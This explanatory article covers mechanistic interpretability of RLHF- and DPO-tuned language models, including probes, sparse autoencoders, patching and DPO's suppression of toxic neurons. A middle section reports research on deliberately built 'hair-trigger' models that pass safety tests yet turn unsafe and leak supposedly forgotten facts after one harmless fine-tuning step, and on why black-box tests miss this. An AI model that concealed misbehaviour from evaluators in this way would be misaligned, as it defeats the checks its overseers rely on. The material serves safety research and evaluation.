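# What mechanistic interpretability reveals about preference-tuned language models

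## How preference training works and how a model's internals are examined

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Developers turn it into a chatbot through further training, part of which uses judgements of which of two answers is better. This part is called preference training, and its main forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). Afterwards, the model behaves differently. For example, it may follow instructions more closely, refuse some requests or write at greater length. Anyone can observe these changes by prompting the model. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the changes inside the model that produce them.

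Mechanistic interpretability studies the mechanisms inside neural networks. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe the field's aim as understanding a network's mechanisms well enough to predict what it will do on any input, or to achieve some other practical goal. They think much work remains before the field gets there.

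Preference training and interpretability serve different purposes. DPO changes a model's weights, the numbers that stay fixed once training ends, but it doesn't explain how the resulting model works. Interpretability methods investigate this without changing the model, mostly by measuring its activations, the numbers it computes afresh for each input.

### From pretraining to preference training

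In pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model then learns to imitate example answers. Preference training usually starts from the SFT model. Some developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Post-training refers to everything after pretraining.

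OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for RLHF in chat models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's outputs. The SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts. The contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of another 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that predicts which answer people would prefer. Reinforcement learning then ran on 31,000 prompts without human labels, because the reward model scored the answers. Any two contractors agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time, so the preference data is fairly noisy.

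To turn comparisons into a score, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the preferred answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $r$ for the score. Then the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Developers fit the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. Because the formula uses only the gap between scores, Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding any constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt changes none of the predicted preferences, so a raw reward score doesn't show whether an answer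 is good in absolute terms.

RLHF then trains the language model, written $\pi_\theta$, to score highly without moving too far from a frozen copy of itself, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the SFT model:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. The penalty is used because the reward model is only reliable on answers like those that people compared. Zhao gives the example of length. If annotators often prefer detailed answers because the short ones leave out something important, the reward model may treat length itself as a sign of quality, and a strongly optimized language model will then pad its answers.

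### DPO, worked through on one pair

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They started from a known result: the best possible solution to the RLHF objective is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the whole rescaled to sum to one. Call $s(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ the log-ratio of an answer. It is positive when the trained model makes the answer likelier than the reference model does. For a model that has reached the best solution, the equation turned around gives the reward:

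$$r(x,y) = \beta\, s(y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ would be hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But it depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from a pair of answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big),$$

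averaged over all pairs in the data.

Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that, partway through training, the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the rejected one. The model then gives the preferred answer about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model gives it, and the rejected answer about 0.37 times. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, and the loss is −log σ(0.3), or about 0.554, down from log 2, or about 0.693, before the first update, when both log-ratios were zero. The next update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of σ(−0.3), or about 0.43. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get a larger weight.

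The DPO loss measures movement relative to the reference model, so a falling loss does not mean that the model now favours the answers people preferred. Suppose the reference model made the rejected answer 148 times as likely as the preferred one, a gap of 5 in log-probability. The same movement of 3 gives the same loss of 0.554, yet the rejected answer is still more than seven times as likely. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, take such cases as proof that the two methods optimise the same objective only when the reference model is good enough. That may overstate the contrast, since by their own formulas the optimum of RLHF can also leave the rejected answer more likely when the reference model is bad enough.

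Both objectives constrain only the model's outputs. The DPO loss contains four probabilities and the constant $\beta$, while the RLHF objective contains the score of a finished answer and a divergence between output distributions. Neither includes activations, and the weights enter only through the probabilities they produce. Training adjusts the weights, potentially all of them, but the objective doesn't constrain how the model arrives at its new probabilities, and models that behave alike can differ inside.

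### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens and keeps a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, for each position in the sequence. The vector passes through several dozen layers, and each layer adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. In Zhao's simplified notation, with $r_\ell(t)$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$,

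$$r_{\ell+1}(t) = r_\ell(t) + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(r_\ell)_t + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell\big(r_\ell(t)\big).$$

Real models add normalisation steps and other details, but they keep the additive form. Every component takes its input from one shared space and adds its output back to it, which makes the rest of the analysis possible.

Attention moves information only from earlier positions to later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts these scores into probabilities. Because attention only runs forwards, as Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread*, a model that reads a passage followed by a question has to carry what it knows about the passage through later positions before it can answer.

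The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It consists of several thousand neurons, and its output is a weighted sum:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(r) = \sum_i m_i(r)\, v_i.$$

Here $m_i(r)$ is the activation of neuron $i$, which depends on the input, and $v_i$ is that neuron's value vector, which is the same for every input. The more active a neuron is, the further it pushes the residual stream in the direction of its value vector, and a neuron that is off contributes nothing. Fine-tuning can therefore alter what an MLP contributes by changing the value vectors, or by leaving them nearly unchanged and changing how strongly the neurons fire. These two kinds of change may be indistinguishable from the model's outputs alone.

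Value vectors are in the same space as the residual stream, so researchers can pass one through the model's final conversion step and list the tokens it makes more likely. They call this technique the logit lens when they apply it to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. It shows a vector's direct effect on the output but not its effects through later layers.

Most neurons do not stand for a single concept. One neuron may respond to city names, date formats and programming keywords. A common explanation, called superposition, is that a model can store more concepts than it has dimensions if it gives each one a direction in activation space and few of them are active at once. Interpretability researchers therefore mostly look for these directions.

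### Probes, sparse autoencoders, patching and steering

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. The researcher collects inputs with known labels, such as true and false statements, records the activations at some layer, and fits a linear function that predicts the label. If the probe works on new examples, the information is present at that layer in an easily readable form. Probes take little compute and are often the first method researchers try. However, a probe finds only what the researcher thought to label, and because activations have thousands of dimensions, it can fit an accidental pattern in the data. Sharkey and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses that other methods must then confirm.

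Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation vector $a$ as a sum of a few directions out of a very large learned dictionary. One common version computes $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(a - b_e) + c_e)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and reconstructs the activation as $\hat a = W_d z + b_d$. Training minimises

$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

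so that the reconstruction is close and most entries of $z$ are zero. Each column of $W_d$ is a feature, ideally one that matches a single concept. (A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once.) An SAE can turn up things nobody was looking for, but its features remain candidates until someone tests them, and the dictionary is lossy. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that put the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature dictionary into GPT-4 in place of the real activations. GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model with a tenth of its pretraining compute. They also report that SAEs trained on pretraining text generally lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat data have one. That is a serious matter for the study of preference training, because a dictionary learned from the wrong text can miss the very thing that tuning added.

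Activation patching tests how an internal state affects a model's output. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as one asking for the capital of France and one asking for the capital of Italy, then repeats the Italy run with one internal state replaced by the corresponding state from the France run. If the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" is 4 in the France run and −4 in the Italy run, and the patch raises the Italy value to 2, it has recovered 6 of the 8 points, or 75% of the difference. The state at that location evidently carries much of the information that separates the two answers, though it may not carry what they share, such as the fact that both are cities. The method also suits the study of preference tuning, because the two runs can come from the model before and after tuning, given the same prompt. Zhao warns against reading too much into a single result.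 A copied state may not fit its new surroundings, and a patch may have no effect because the model has a second route to the same answer.

In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a chosen direction $d$ to the activations while the model runs ($a \leftarrow a + \alpha d$) and observes how the output changes. If adding a direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, that direction is sufficient for refusal in those contexts. In ablation, the researcher sets a feature or component to zero. If the model then stops refusing, that feature or component was necessary for refusal on the prompts tested. Neither result implies the other. Steering can cause a behaviour through a mechanism the model never uses otherwise, and after an ablation another component may produce the behaviour on other prompts. Large values of $\alpha$ also produce activations unlike any the model normally has, so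 a large effect at high strength is weaker evidence than a modest one at low strength.

### Information that is readable and information that is used

A probe can detect information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. It is easy to mistake the presence of information for evidence that the model relies on it, and the study by Laubrock shows how much the two can differ.

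One study gave six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions German texts and asked whether a human or an AI had written each one. Probes on the models' activations separated the two classes well. The models' own answers separated them poorly, and often leaned more towards "AI" on the human texts than on the AI texts. A general bias towards answering "human" cannot explain this reversal, because it would shift all the scores equally without changing their order. Post-training lowered the answers' sensitivity, measured as $d'$ (the distance between the two classes in units of their spread), by an average of 0.34.

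These models appeared unable to tell human from AI text in a behavioural test, even though a probe could detect the distinction in their internal states. To find where the information was lost, Laubrock patched states between checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different points in training). From the middle layers onward, patching the states at positions after the text transferred the change between checkpoints, while patching the text's own states did not. Post-training had therefore left the text's representation largely intact and mainly changed how later positions turned it into an answer. In one of the two models he patched, however, the text's own states also contributed in the lower layers.

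Simple classifiers that count words and short word sequences also separated the texts well, so a successful probe shows little more than that the model encodes the words it reads. The German texts are private, so others cannot repeat the experiment exactly. Laubrock therefore added a task on public data, in which models judged whether statements, some of them negated, were true. Probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly, and this time post-training corrected their answers. Post-training can evidently connect a model's answers to information it already encodes, as well as disconnect them.

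### What an explanation may explain

If a researcher offers to explain why a model writes longer answers after preference training, they might mean more than one thing.

Researchers might report, for example, that a direction that used to be strongly active near the end of an answer is now less active there. Comparing the two models' activations is enough to establish this difference, but the direction may have nothing to do with the answer's length.

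Researchers might also identify which components carry the change. To do this, they have to intervene, for example by copying the old activations back at certain neurons and seeing the answers get shorter, then copying them back elsewhere and seeing no effect. Zhao reserves the term "mechanistic explanation" for accounts that point to particular parts, show how they fit together, predict behaviour on new examples and survive interventions like these.

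Even a complete account of a model's components does not explain why training produced them, which depends on the data and the objective. The preferred answers in the comparison data may have been longer, as in Zhao's example, or the annotators may have cared about accuracy and the more accurate answers happened to be longer. Inspecting the finished model cannot settle this alone, and the direct way to find out is to change the data and train again. For his authorship task, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but were inverted on chat messages, consistent with a probe he had trained only on news texts. The small set of added labels, though all correct, had determined the direction of the model's answers even on texts where that direction was wrong.

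Papers in this area do not always make clear which kind of finding they offer. Those that report what changed often have titles that imply they explain a mechanism, and readers can easily mistake a finding about components for one about the training method.

### Several training stages in one released model

Comparing a released chat model with its base model shows the combined effect of all post-training, so it can't isolate the effect of preference training. OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, went through SFT on 939,000 examples, then DPO on 378,000, and then reinforcement learning with checkable answers on 29,900, according to *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025). A feature found in the final model but not the base model could come from any of these stages. SFT used most of the examples, and in the two models for which Laubrock had a checkpoint from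 every stage, the change he found in the answers arose during SFT, before any preference training.

Some base models have already been trained on the kind of material that SFT uses. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, put instruction data and worked-out reasoning into a late phase of base-model training to prepare the model for post-training. A comparison that starts from such a base model will understate the effect of this material.

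When a model's SFT and DPO checkpoints are both public, researchers can compare them to see what the DPO stage changed. The SFT checkpoint is usually also the reference model in the DPO loss. Most developers of open models publish only the final model, but *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists several families with separate checkpoints after SFT and after DPO, including OLMo 2 at four sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters, Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and Zephyr. Researchers who cannot use one of these can run the preference stage themselves on a model they already have, but their training run will be smaller and simpler than the ones behind commercial chatbots.

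Even comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints need care, because a preference stage can train more than preferences about tone or safety. The InstructGPT developers mixed pretraining updates into their reinforcement learning to keep the model from getting worse at standard language tasks, so part of the difference between their SFT model and their final model comes from additional pretraining. Olmo 3's DPO stage uses some pairs chosen to extend the model's reasoning ability, and for the chat version Ettinger and colleagues adjusted the length of the answers in the pairs to encourage brevity. A length-related feature found in the chat model after DPO therefore probably reflects that adjustment.

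## Models that behave alike but differ inside

Two models can give the same answer to every prompt and still compute it differently. This can matter when developers fine-tune a model again after testing it, as they often do, because fine-tuning changes the weights, where the two models differ. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that the same update can leave one model harmless and make the other misbehave, even if no test of their outputs could tell them apart beforehand.

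### Two parameters and one training step

The effect appears even in the model $f(x) = a \cdot b \cdot x$, which multiplies its input by $b$ and then by $a$. The model returns its input unchanged with both $(a, b) = (1, 1)$ and $(a, b) = (10, 0.1)$, so no input can distinguish the two settings.

We now train both models on one example, $x = 1$ with target 0, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.01. Both models initially output 1, so the error is 1. The gradient for $a$ is the error times $b$, and the gradient for $b$ is the error times $a$. In the first model, both parameters move from 1 to 0.99, and the output falls to about 0.98. In the second, $a$ hardly moves, but $b$ has a gradient of 10 and drops from 0.1 to 0, so the output falls to 0.

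For any pair with $ab = 1$, the output after a step of size $\eta$ is

$$1 - \eta\,(a^2 + b^2) + \eta^2.$$

Behaviour before the training step depends only on the product $ab$, while the response to training depends on $a^2 + b^2$. Suppose −3 is a forbidden answer to the input 1. The (1, 1) model does not give it at any step size, because its output after the step is $(1-\eta)^2$, which cannot be negative. A model with (20, 0.05) also returns its input unchanged at first, but a step of 0.01 changes its output to about −3.

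### The theorem

Bakman and colleagues define alignment narrowly, in terms of a set of forbidden input-output pairs, such as a question about making a bomb together with any usable answer. A model is statically aligned if it produces none of these pairs. It is robust to an update dataset if it still produces none after one gradient step on that data, whatever the step size.

The paper's main theorem shows that static alignment does not imply robustness, and that no black-box evaluation can certify robustness, even with unlimited queries. A black-box evaluation uses only inputs and outputs, not weights or activations. The theorem holds for any forbidden set and any update dataset, including a completely harmless one.

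The proof extends the two-parameter trick to matrices. Write the last linear layer of a network as a product $W_2 W_1$, and pick any invertible matrix $A$. Replace $W_2$ with $W_2 A$ and $W_1$ with $A^{-1} W_1$. In the product $A$ cancels, so the network computes exactly the same function. It does not cancel in the gradients. Let $\bar{x}$ be the sum of the update inputs, each weighted by the model's error on it, and let $S = AA^\top$. For some other input $x_0$, write $u = W_1\bar{x}$ and $v = W_1 x_0$ for the two hidden vectors, and $w$ for $W_2$ turned into a column. One step then changes the output on $x_0$ by

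$$-\eta\,\big[(\bar{x}\cdot x_0)\, w^\top S\, w + u^\top S^{-1} v\big] + \eta^2 c,$$

where $c$ does not depend on $S$. (In the example above, moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) means $S = 100$, and $S + S^{-1}$ gives the same 100.01 as $a^2 + b^2$.) If the hidden layer has at least two units, a suitable $S$ can make the new output on $x_0$ equal any chosen number, including a forbidden one.

The formal version assumes that the output is a single number, the loss is squared error, and the update changes only the last two layers. It also requires that the model make some error on the update data and that, roughly speaking, $\bar{x}$ and $x_0$ be neither orthogonal nor parallel once inside the hidden layer. The last two conditions exclude only coincidences. The first three are more restrictive, although Bakman and colleagues expect the proof to carry over to other differentiable losses. The proof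 also first replaces the original network with a multilayer perceptron that approximates it, so it does not apply directly to a transformer.

A second theorem concerns how much misbehaviour a model can hide. In a two-page summary of the work, Bakman and colleagues state that in a model with hidden width $h$, a single update can bring out up to $h - 1$ forbidden pairs at once. This maximum grows linearly with width because each forbidden pair adds one equation that $S$ has to satisfy, and a wider hidden layer supplies more unknowns. The theorem does not establish whether any real model hides misbehaviour in this way.

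### Two language models that fail after one update

To see whether language models can behave this way, Bakman and colleagues further trained two small open chat models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, on an adversarial objective. This objective rewarded good answers at the model's current weights and bad answers at the weights it would have after one gradient step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions. The resulting models are model organisms, which researchers deliberately train to have a known property.

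As a causal test, the experiment applies the same single update to each original model and its fragile version, and compares them before and after. Both originals had already been through their developers' post-training, so the comparison isolates the adversarial training. The table gives the scores for Llama at a step size of 0.0001.

| Test and model | Before | Same 32 Alpaca examples | Other Alpaca examples | Dolly (instructions) | GSM8K (school maths) |
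|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety on AdvBench, original | 0.975 | 0.973 | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.975 |
| Safety on AdvBench, fragile | 0.954 | 0.085 | 0.094 | 0.223 | 0.923 |
| Trivia accuracy, original | 0.588 | 0.582 | 0.578 | 0.575 | 0.578 |
| Trivia accuracy, fragile | 0.549 | 0.062 | 0.081 | 0.526 | 0.549 |
| Recall of "forgotten" facts, original | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Recall of "forgotten" facts, fragile | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

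The "forgotten" facts, which the model was supposed to keep private, concern fictitious authors. Mistral's safety score on AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions, fell from 0.948 to 0.044 after the Alpaca update. A classifier judged whether each answer was safe. A behavioural test before the update would have found two ordinary, well-behaved models.

The failure also persisted after longer training. After 200 steps on the original Alpaca examples, the fragile Llama still scored only 0.185 on AdvBench, and after 200 steps on other Alpaca examples it scored 0.317. But when Bakman and colleagues tried to build a model that would fail after a step ten times smaller, they got one that was already unsafe before the update and changed little after it.

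The fragile models score slightly differently from the originals before the update, so they do not compute exactly the same function, and a thorough enough black-box test might detect them. Bakman and colleagues concede this but reply that whoever builds such a model can add any known benchmark to its training data. That works for published benchmarks, but not for questions the builder never anticipated. The theorem rules out detection by any black-box test, while the experiments show only that these models pass the tests Bakman and colleagues ran.

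The evidence on size is also weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract refers to model scale, but Bakman and colleagues tested a single 3-billion-parameter Llama and varied the rank of its LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to a frozen model. They trained the model to reveal random token sequences only after an update. As the rank rose from 2 to 16, the number of sequences it could conceal grew roughly in proportion. This supports a link between the number of trainable parameters and how much a model can conceal, but the experiment did not test whether larger models can conceal more.

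### Whether ordinary training produces such models

Bakman and colleagues do not claim that hair-trigger models arise in normal training, and the two-parameter model gives a reason to doubt that they do. If training takes very small steps, $a^2$ and $b^2$ change by equal amounts, so their difference stays fixed. A model that starts with $a$ and $b$ of similar size can't drift to (10, 0.1), where the difference is 99.99. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) cites a proof that such conservation laws hold for several symmetries of neural networks. Real training follows them only approximately, because its steps are larger and most optimisers rescale the gradient. Even so, a lopsided model probably has to be made deliberately. The DPO loss wouldn't penalise such a model, because the loss depends only on output probabilities.

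Milder fragility occurs without an adversary. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with models aligned by SFT or DPO that refused nearly every harmful request. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the models complied with up to 85.7% of such requests. This took far more training than one gradient step on ordinary data, but users do this kind of fine-tuning every day.

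Post-training seems to make some models more fragile and others less. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open models to nine kinds of tampering, mostly fine-tuning, and scored how harmful the models became on a scale from 0 to 1. The post-trained Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 under malicious attacks, against 0.84 for its base model. In the Llama 3 family, the post-trained versions usually became more harmful than their base models, apparently because they wrote better answers to harmful requests while refusing about as often. Neither comparison separates the effect of preference training from that of the rest of post-training.

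### What interpretability would have to read

The theorem shows that facts about a model's weights can determine its future behaviour when its present outputs do not, but it does not show that interpretability will find those facts. Bakman and colleagues call for white-box evaluation, which has access to weights and activations, but they did not try any interpretability method on their fragile models.

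A linear probe on the hidden layer would not distinguish the two models in any of the proof's pairs. The second model's hidden vector is the first's multiplied by $A^{-1}$, so any linear probe that works on one model can be converted into an equally accurate probe on the other. Both models encode the same information about the input, but they differ in how their weights respond to a gradient, which a probe doesn't measure.

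It can also be a mistake to assume that an internal difference affects behavior. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives examples of networks that compute exactly the same function, although the patterns of similarity among their internal representations are nearly uncorrelated. The large internal difference between two such networks has no effect on any current output, though it might matter after further training.

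After an aligned model stopped refusing harmful requests following harmless fine-tuning, Guo and colleagues used the logit lens to compare it with the original version. In the fine-tuned model, the score for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. They then patched activations between the two versions and found that the final layer had the largest effect on whether the model refused. Outputs alone would have shown that the model had stopped refusing, but not that a refusal signal remained inside it. However, a behavioural experiment also suggested that the signal remained, since starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase halved the rate of harmful compliance without changing the weights.

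An internal measurement is useful as a warning only if it reveals the risk in an aligned model before anyone fine-tunes it. Guo and colleagues measured how sharply the probability of a refusal responds to small changes in the weights. Across most layers, this sensitivity was about a hundred times lower in the aligned model than in the baseline, which would, if anything, have suggested that the model was safe. It rose 11.2-fold in one part of the last layer, but only after the harmless fine-tuning. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues from theory that alignment depends on a few directions where the model is highly sensitive, and expresses the hope that this will lead to diagnostics that predict failure. The two accounts disagree about how sensitive an aligned model is before its alignment fails, so a low sensitivity reading is not yet a good reason to trust a model.

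### Testing after further fine-tuning

A simpler way to find out how a model responds to an update is to apply the update to a copy and test the copy. This requires the weights or a fine-tuning service, but no understanding of the internals. The theorem does not rule this out, and Bakman and colleagues list behaviour after an update among the things that certification could examine. In the two-parameter model, one training step is enough to find $a^2 + b^2$ and so predict the response to a step of any other size.

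*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) proposed making such modifications a standard part of testing, and found that the success of some of them correlates with the success of held-out prompt-based attacks. Hossain and colleagues automated the approach, trying 40 training configurations for each pair of model and attack. In all 21 of their models, the worst attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. A test this severe can't single out a model with a hidden weakness, because every model fails it. One harmless gradient step is a better test, because it left the original Llama almost unchanged but broke the fragile one.

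But users will choose updates other than the one the tester chose. Someone who tested the fragile Llama with one step on school maths would have measured a safety score of 0.923 and approved it, and a user could have made it unsafe with one step on general instructions. Step size matters too. A version built to fail after a step ten times larger also failed on the maths data, with its average harm score on AdvBench rising from 1.03 to 4.85 on a scale from 1 to 5. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) expect testing after fine-tuning to expose dormant behaviours that surface over longer runs, including DPO runs, but their results also varied with the dataset, optimiser and learning rate.

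Short tests may also understate how much alignment a model loses over a long training run. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* derives a law by which this loss grows with the fourth power of training time. If the law holds, a test one-tenth as long as the real run would show only a ten-thousandth of the loss.

More tests help, but they can't cover every case. In the theorem's setting, each output measured after an update gives one equation about the matrix $S$, which has about 4.5 million independent entries when the hidden width is 3,000. A developer who knows the next update in full doesn't need to determine these entries, because they can apply the update and test the result before release. This isn't possible for a developer who publishes the weights, since anyone can then fine-tune the model with updates the developer hasn't seen.

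## How preference training reduced toxic text in four language models

Bakman and colleagues had to build their models to hide a behaviour, but ordinary preference training can also hide a behaviour without removing it. Researchers have studied this most closely for toxic text, such as insults, slurs and obscenities. Lee, Bai and colleagues gave the first detailed account in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic, then looked for what had changed inside it. Ten months later, in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues measured how much of the improvement was explained by the neurons central to that account. They found about 24% in GPT-2 medium and about 2.5% in one newer model. Andrew Lee, who led the first study, is a co-author of the second study's revised version, dated June 2025.

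Both studies applied DPO to pretrained models without supervised fine-tuning first, so any difference between a model before and after DPO is due to it. The differences between a released chatbot and its pretrained model rarely come from DPO alone.

### Finding toxicity in GPT-2 medium

GPT-2 medium is an OpenAI model from 2019 with 355 million parameters. It has 24 layers with 4,096 MLP neurons each, or 98,304 in total. Lee and colleagues first trained a linear probe on 561,808 online comments with human labels for toxicity. The probe used the residual stream at the last layer, averaged over all tokens in a comment, and classified 94% of held-out comments correctly.

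A linear probe is a direction in the residual stream, so Lee and colleagues could compare it with the model's value vectors, the fixed vectors that neurons add to the stream. They picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. Viewed through the logit lens, many of them promote tokens with a recognisable theme. One in layer 19 promotes swear words, and one in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

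Lee and colleagues then tested whether these directions affect what the model writes. They gave it 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, chosen because language models tend to continue them in a very toxic way. Perspective API, an automated classifier, scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. The unmodified model averaged 0.453. Subtracting the probe direction from the last layer lowered the average to 0.245, and subtracting the single value vector from layer 19 lowered it to 0.305. The directions can therefore influence toxicity in the original model, but this doesn't establish that DPO uses them, since the researchers chose how much to subtract.

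### The training pairs and the result

Lee and colleagues built the preference data by prompting GPT-2 with sentences from Wikipedia. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's own, produced by always taking the most likely next token. They generated the rejected continuation from the same model using PPLM, a technique that adjusts activations during generation to raise a classifier's score, with the toxicity probe as the classifier. This produced 24,576 pairs, though training converged after about 6,000.

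No person compared any of these answers, so the experiment tests the DPO algorithm on an artificial preference. Because the probe was used to help generate the rejected texts, DPO was training the model away from text that the probe direction produces. Movement away from that direction was therefore to be expected in an analysis using the same probe. Yang and colleagues used the same pairs, so their study doesn't remove this problem.

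After DPO, the average toxicity score on the 1,199 prompts was 0.208, less than half of what it had been. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose slightly from 21.7 to 23.3. F1, which compares the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences with the real ones, barely changed (0.193 before, 0.195 after). Someone who tested only the model's behaviour would have concluded from these numbers that DPO had made it much less toxic and slightly less fluent.

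Preference training seemed to change almost nothing inside the models. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction. This included the toxic value vectors, and the neurons that promote swear words still promoted them when they fired.

### The offset account

They fired less, however. An MLP neuron's activation depends on its key vector $k$, a second fixed vector that determines which inputs activate it:

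$$m = \sigma(k \cdot x),$$

where $x$ is the residual stream on its way into the MLP and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. (Here $\sigma$ is GPT-2's activation function, GeLU, and not the logistic function from the DPO loss.) If $k$ has hardly changed and $m$ has dropped, then $x$ must have changed. Lee and colleagues compared the residual streams of the two models on the same prompts and found a fairly consistent shift, which they call an offset. According to their account, the offset moves the residual stream out of the region where it would activate the toxic neurons.

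Suppose a toxic neuron has $k \cdot x = 1.5$ before DPO, which gives it an activation of about 1.40. If the offset has length 2 and the key vector has a component of −0.7 along it, the dot product falls by 1.4 to 0.1, and the activation falls to about 0.05. The neuron is now almost inactive, although its key and value vectors have not changed.

No weight moved very far, but Lee and colleagues were surprised to find that most value vectors in the layers before the toxic neurons had shifted in the *opposite* direction to the offset. These shifts can produce the offset because GeLU returns a small negative number for negative inputs instead of zero, so a neuron that counts as inactive still subtracts a little of its value vector from the residual stream. Most of GPT-2 medium's neurons are in this state most of the time. Yang and colleagues later found that 87% of the model's neurons had a negative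 average activation.

Take an inactive neuron with an activation of −0.1, and suppose DPO moves its value vector by −0.02 along the direction of the offset. The contribution changes by

$$(-0.1) \times (-0.02) = +0.002,$$

which is a step in the direction of the offset. One neuron makes no practical difference, but a thousand such neurons together contribute 2, the whole offset in the example above. (These numbers are illustrative.)

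The arrangement also protects the rest of the model's behaviour, because no single value vector has to move far. But it depends on the neurons staying inactive. If one of them had an activation of 3 on another prompt, the same shift would contribute −0.06 and cancel the contributions of thirty inactive neurons.

Lee and colleagues also restored the old behaviour with a small edit to the tuned model, which supports their claim that DPO bypassed the capability rather than removing it.

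### How much the toxic neurons explain

Lee and colleagues had evidence that the toxic neurons can produce toxic text and that they fire less after DPO. This evidence fits two explanations. The model may have become less toxic because these neurons fired less, or DPO may have lowered toxicity mostly by other means, with the reduced firing playing only a minor part. The restored behaviour fits both explanations too, because making a neuron that promotes swear words fire more should produce more swearing, however DPO had reduced it.

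Earlier work had not measured how much of the drop in toxicity comes from dampening the toxic neurons, so Yang and colleagues measured it with activation patching. They took the original model, set the activations of the toxic neurons to their values after DPO, changed nothing else, and measured how far toxicity fell. If DPO works by dampening those neurons, the patched model should produce about as little toxic text as the DPO model.

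They did this for GPT-2 medium and for three newer pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, after training each with DPO. For each model they trained a new toxicity probe and took the 256 neurons whose value vectors were most aligned with it, twice as many as Lee and colleagues had used. In GPT-2 medium, toxicity fell from 0.545 to 0.465, while DPO had lowered it to 0.210. The patch therefore reproduced 0.080 of a reduction of 0.335, or 24%. It reproduced 16.5% of the reduction in Mistral, 3.1% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. (Yang and colleagues scored toxicity with a different classifier, Detoxify, so their scores for GPT-2 can't be compared with the earlier ones.)

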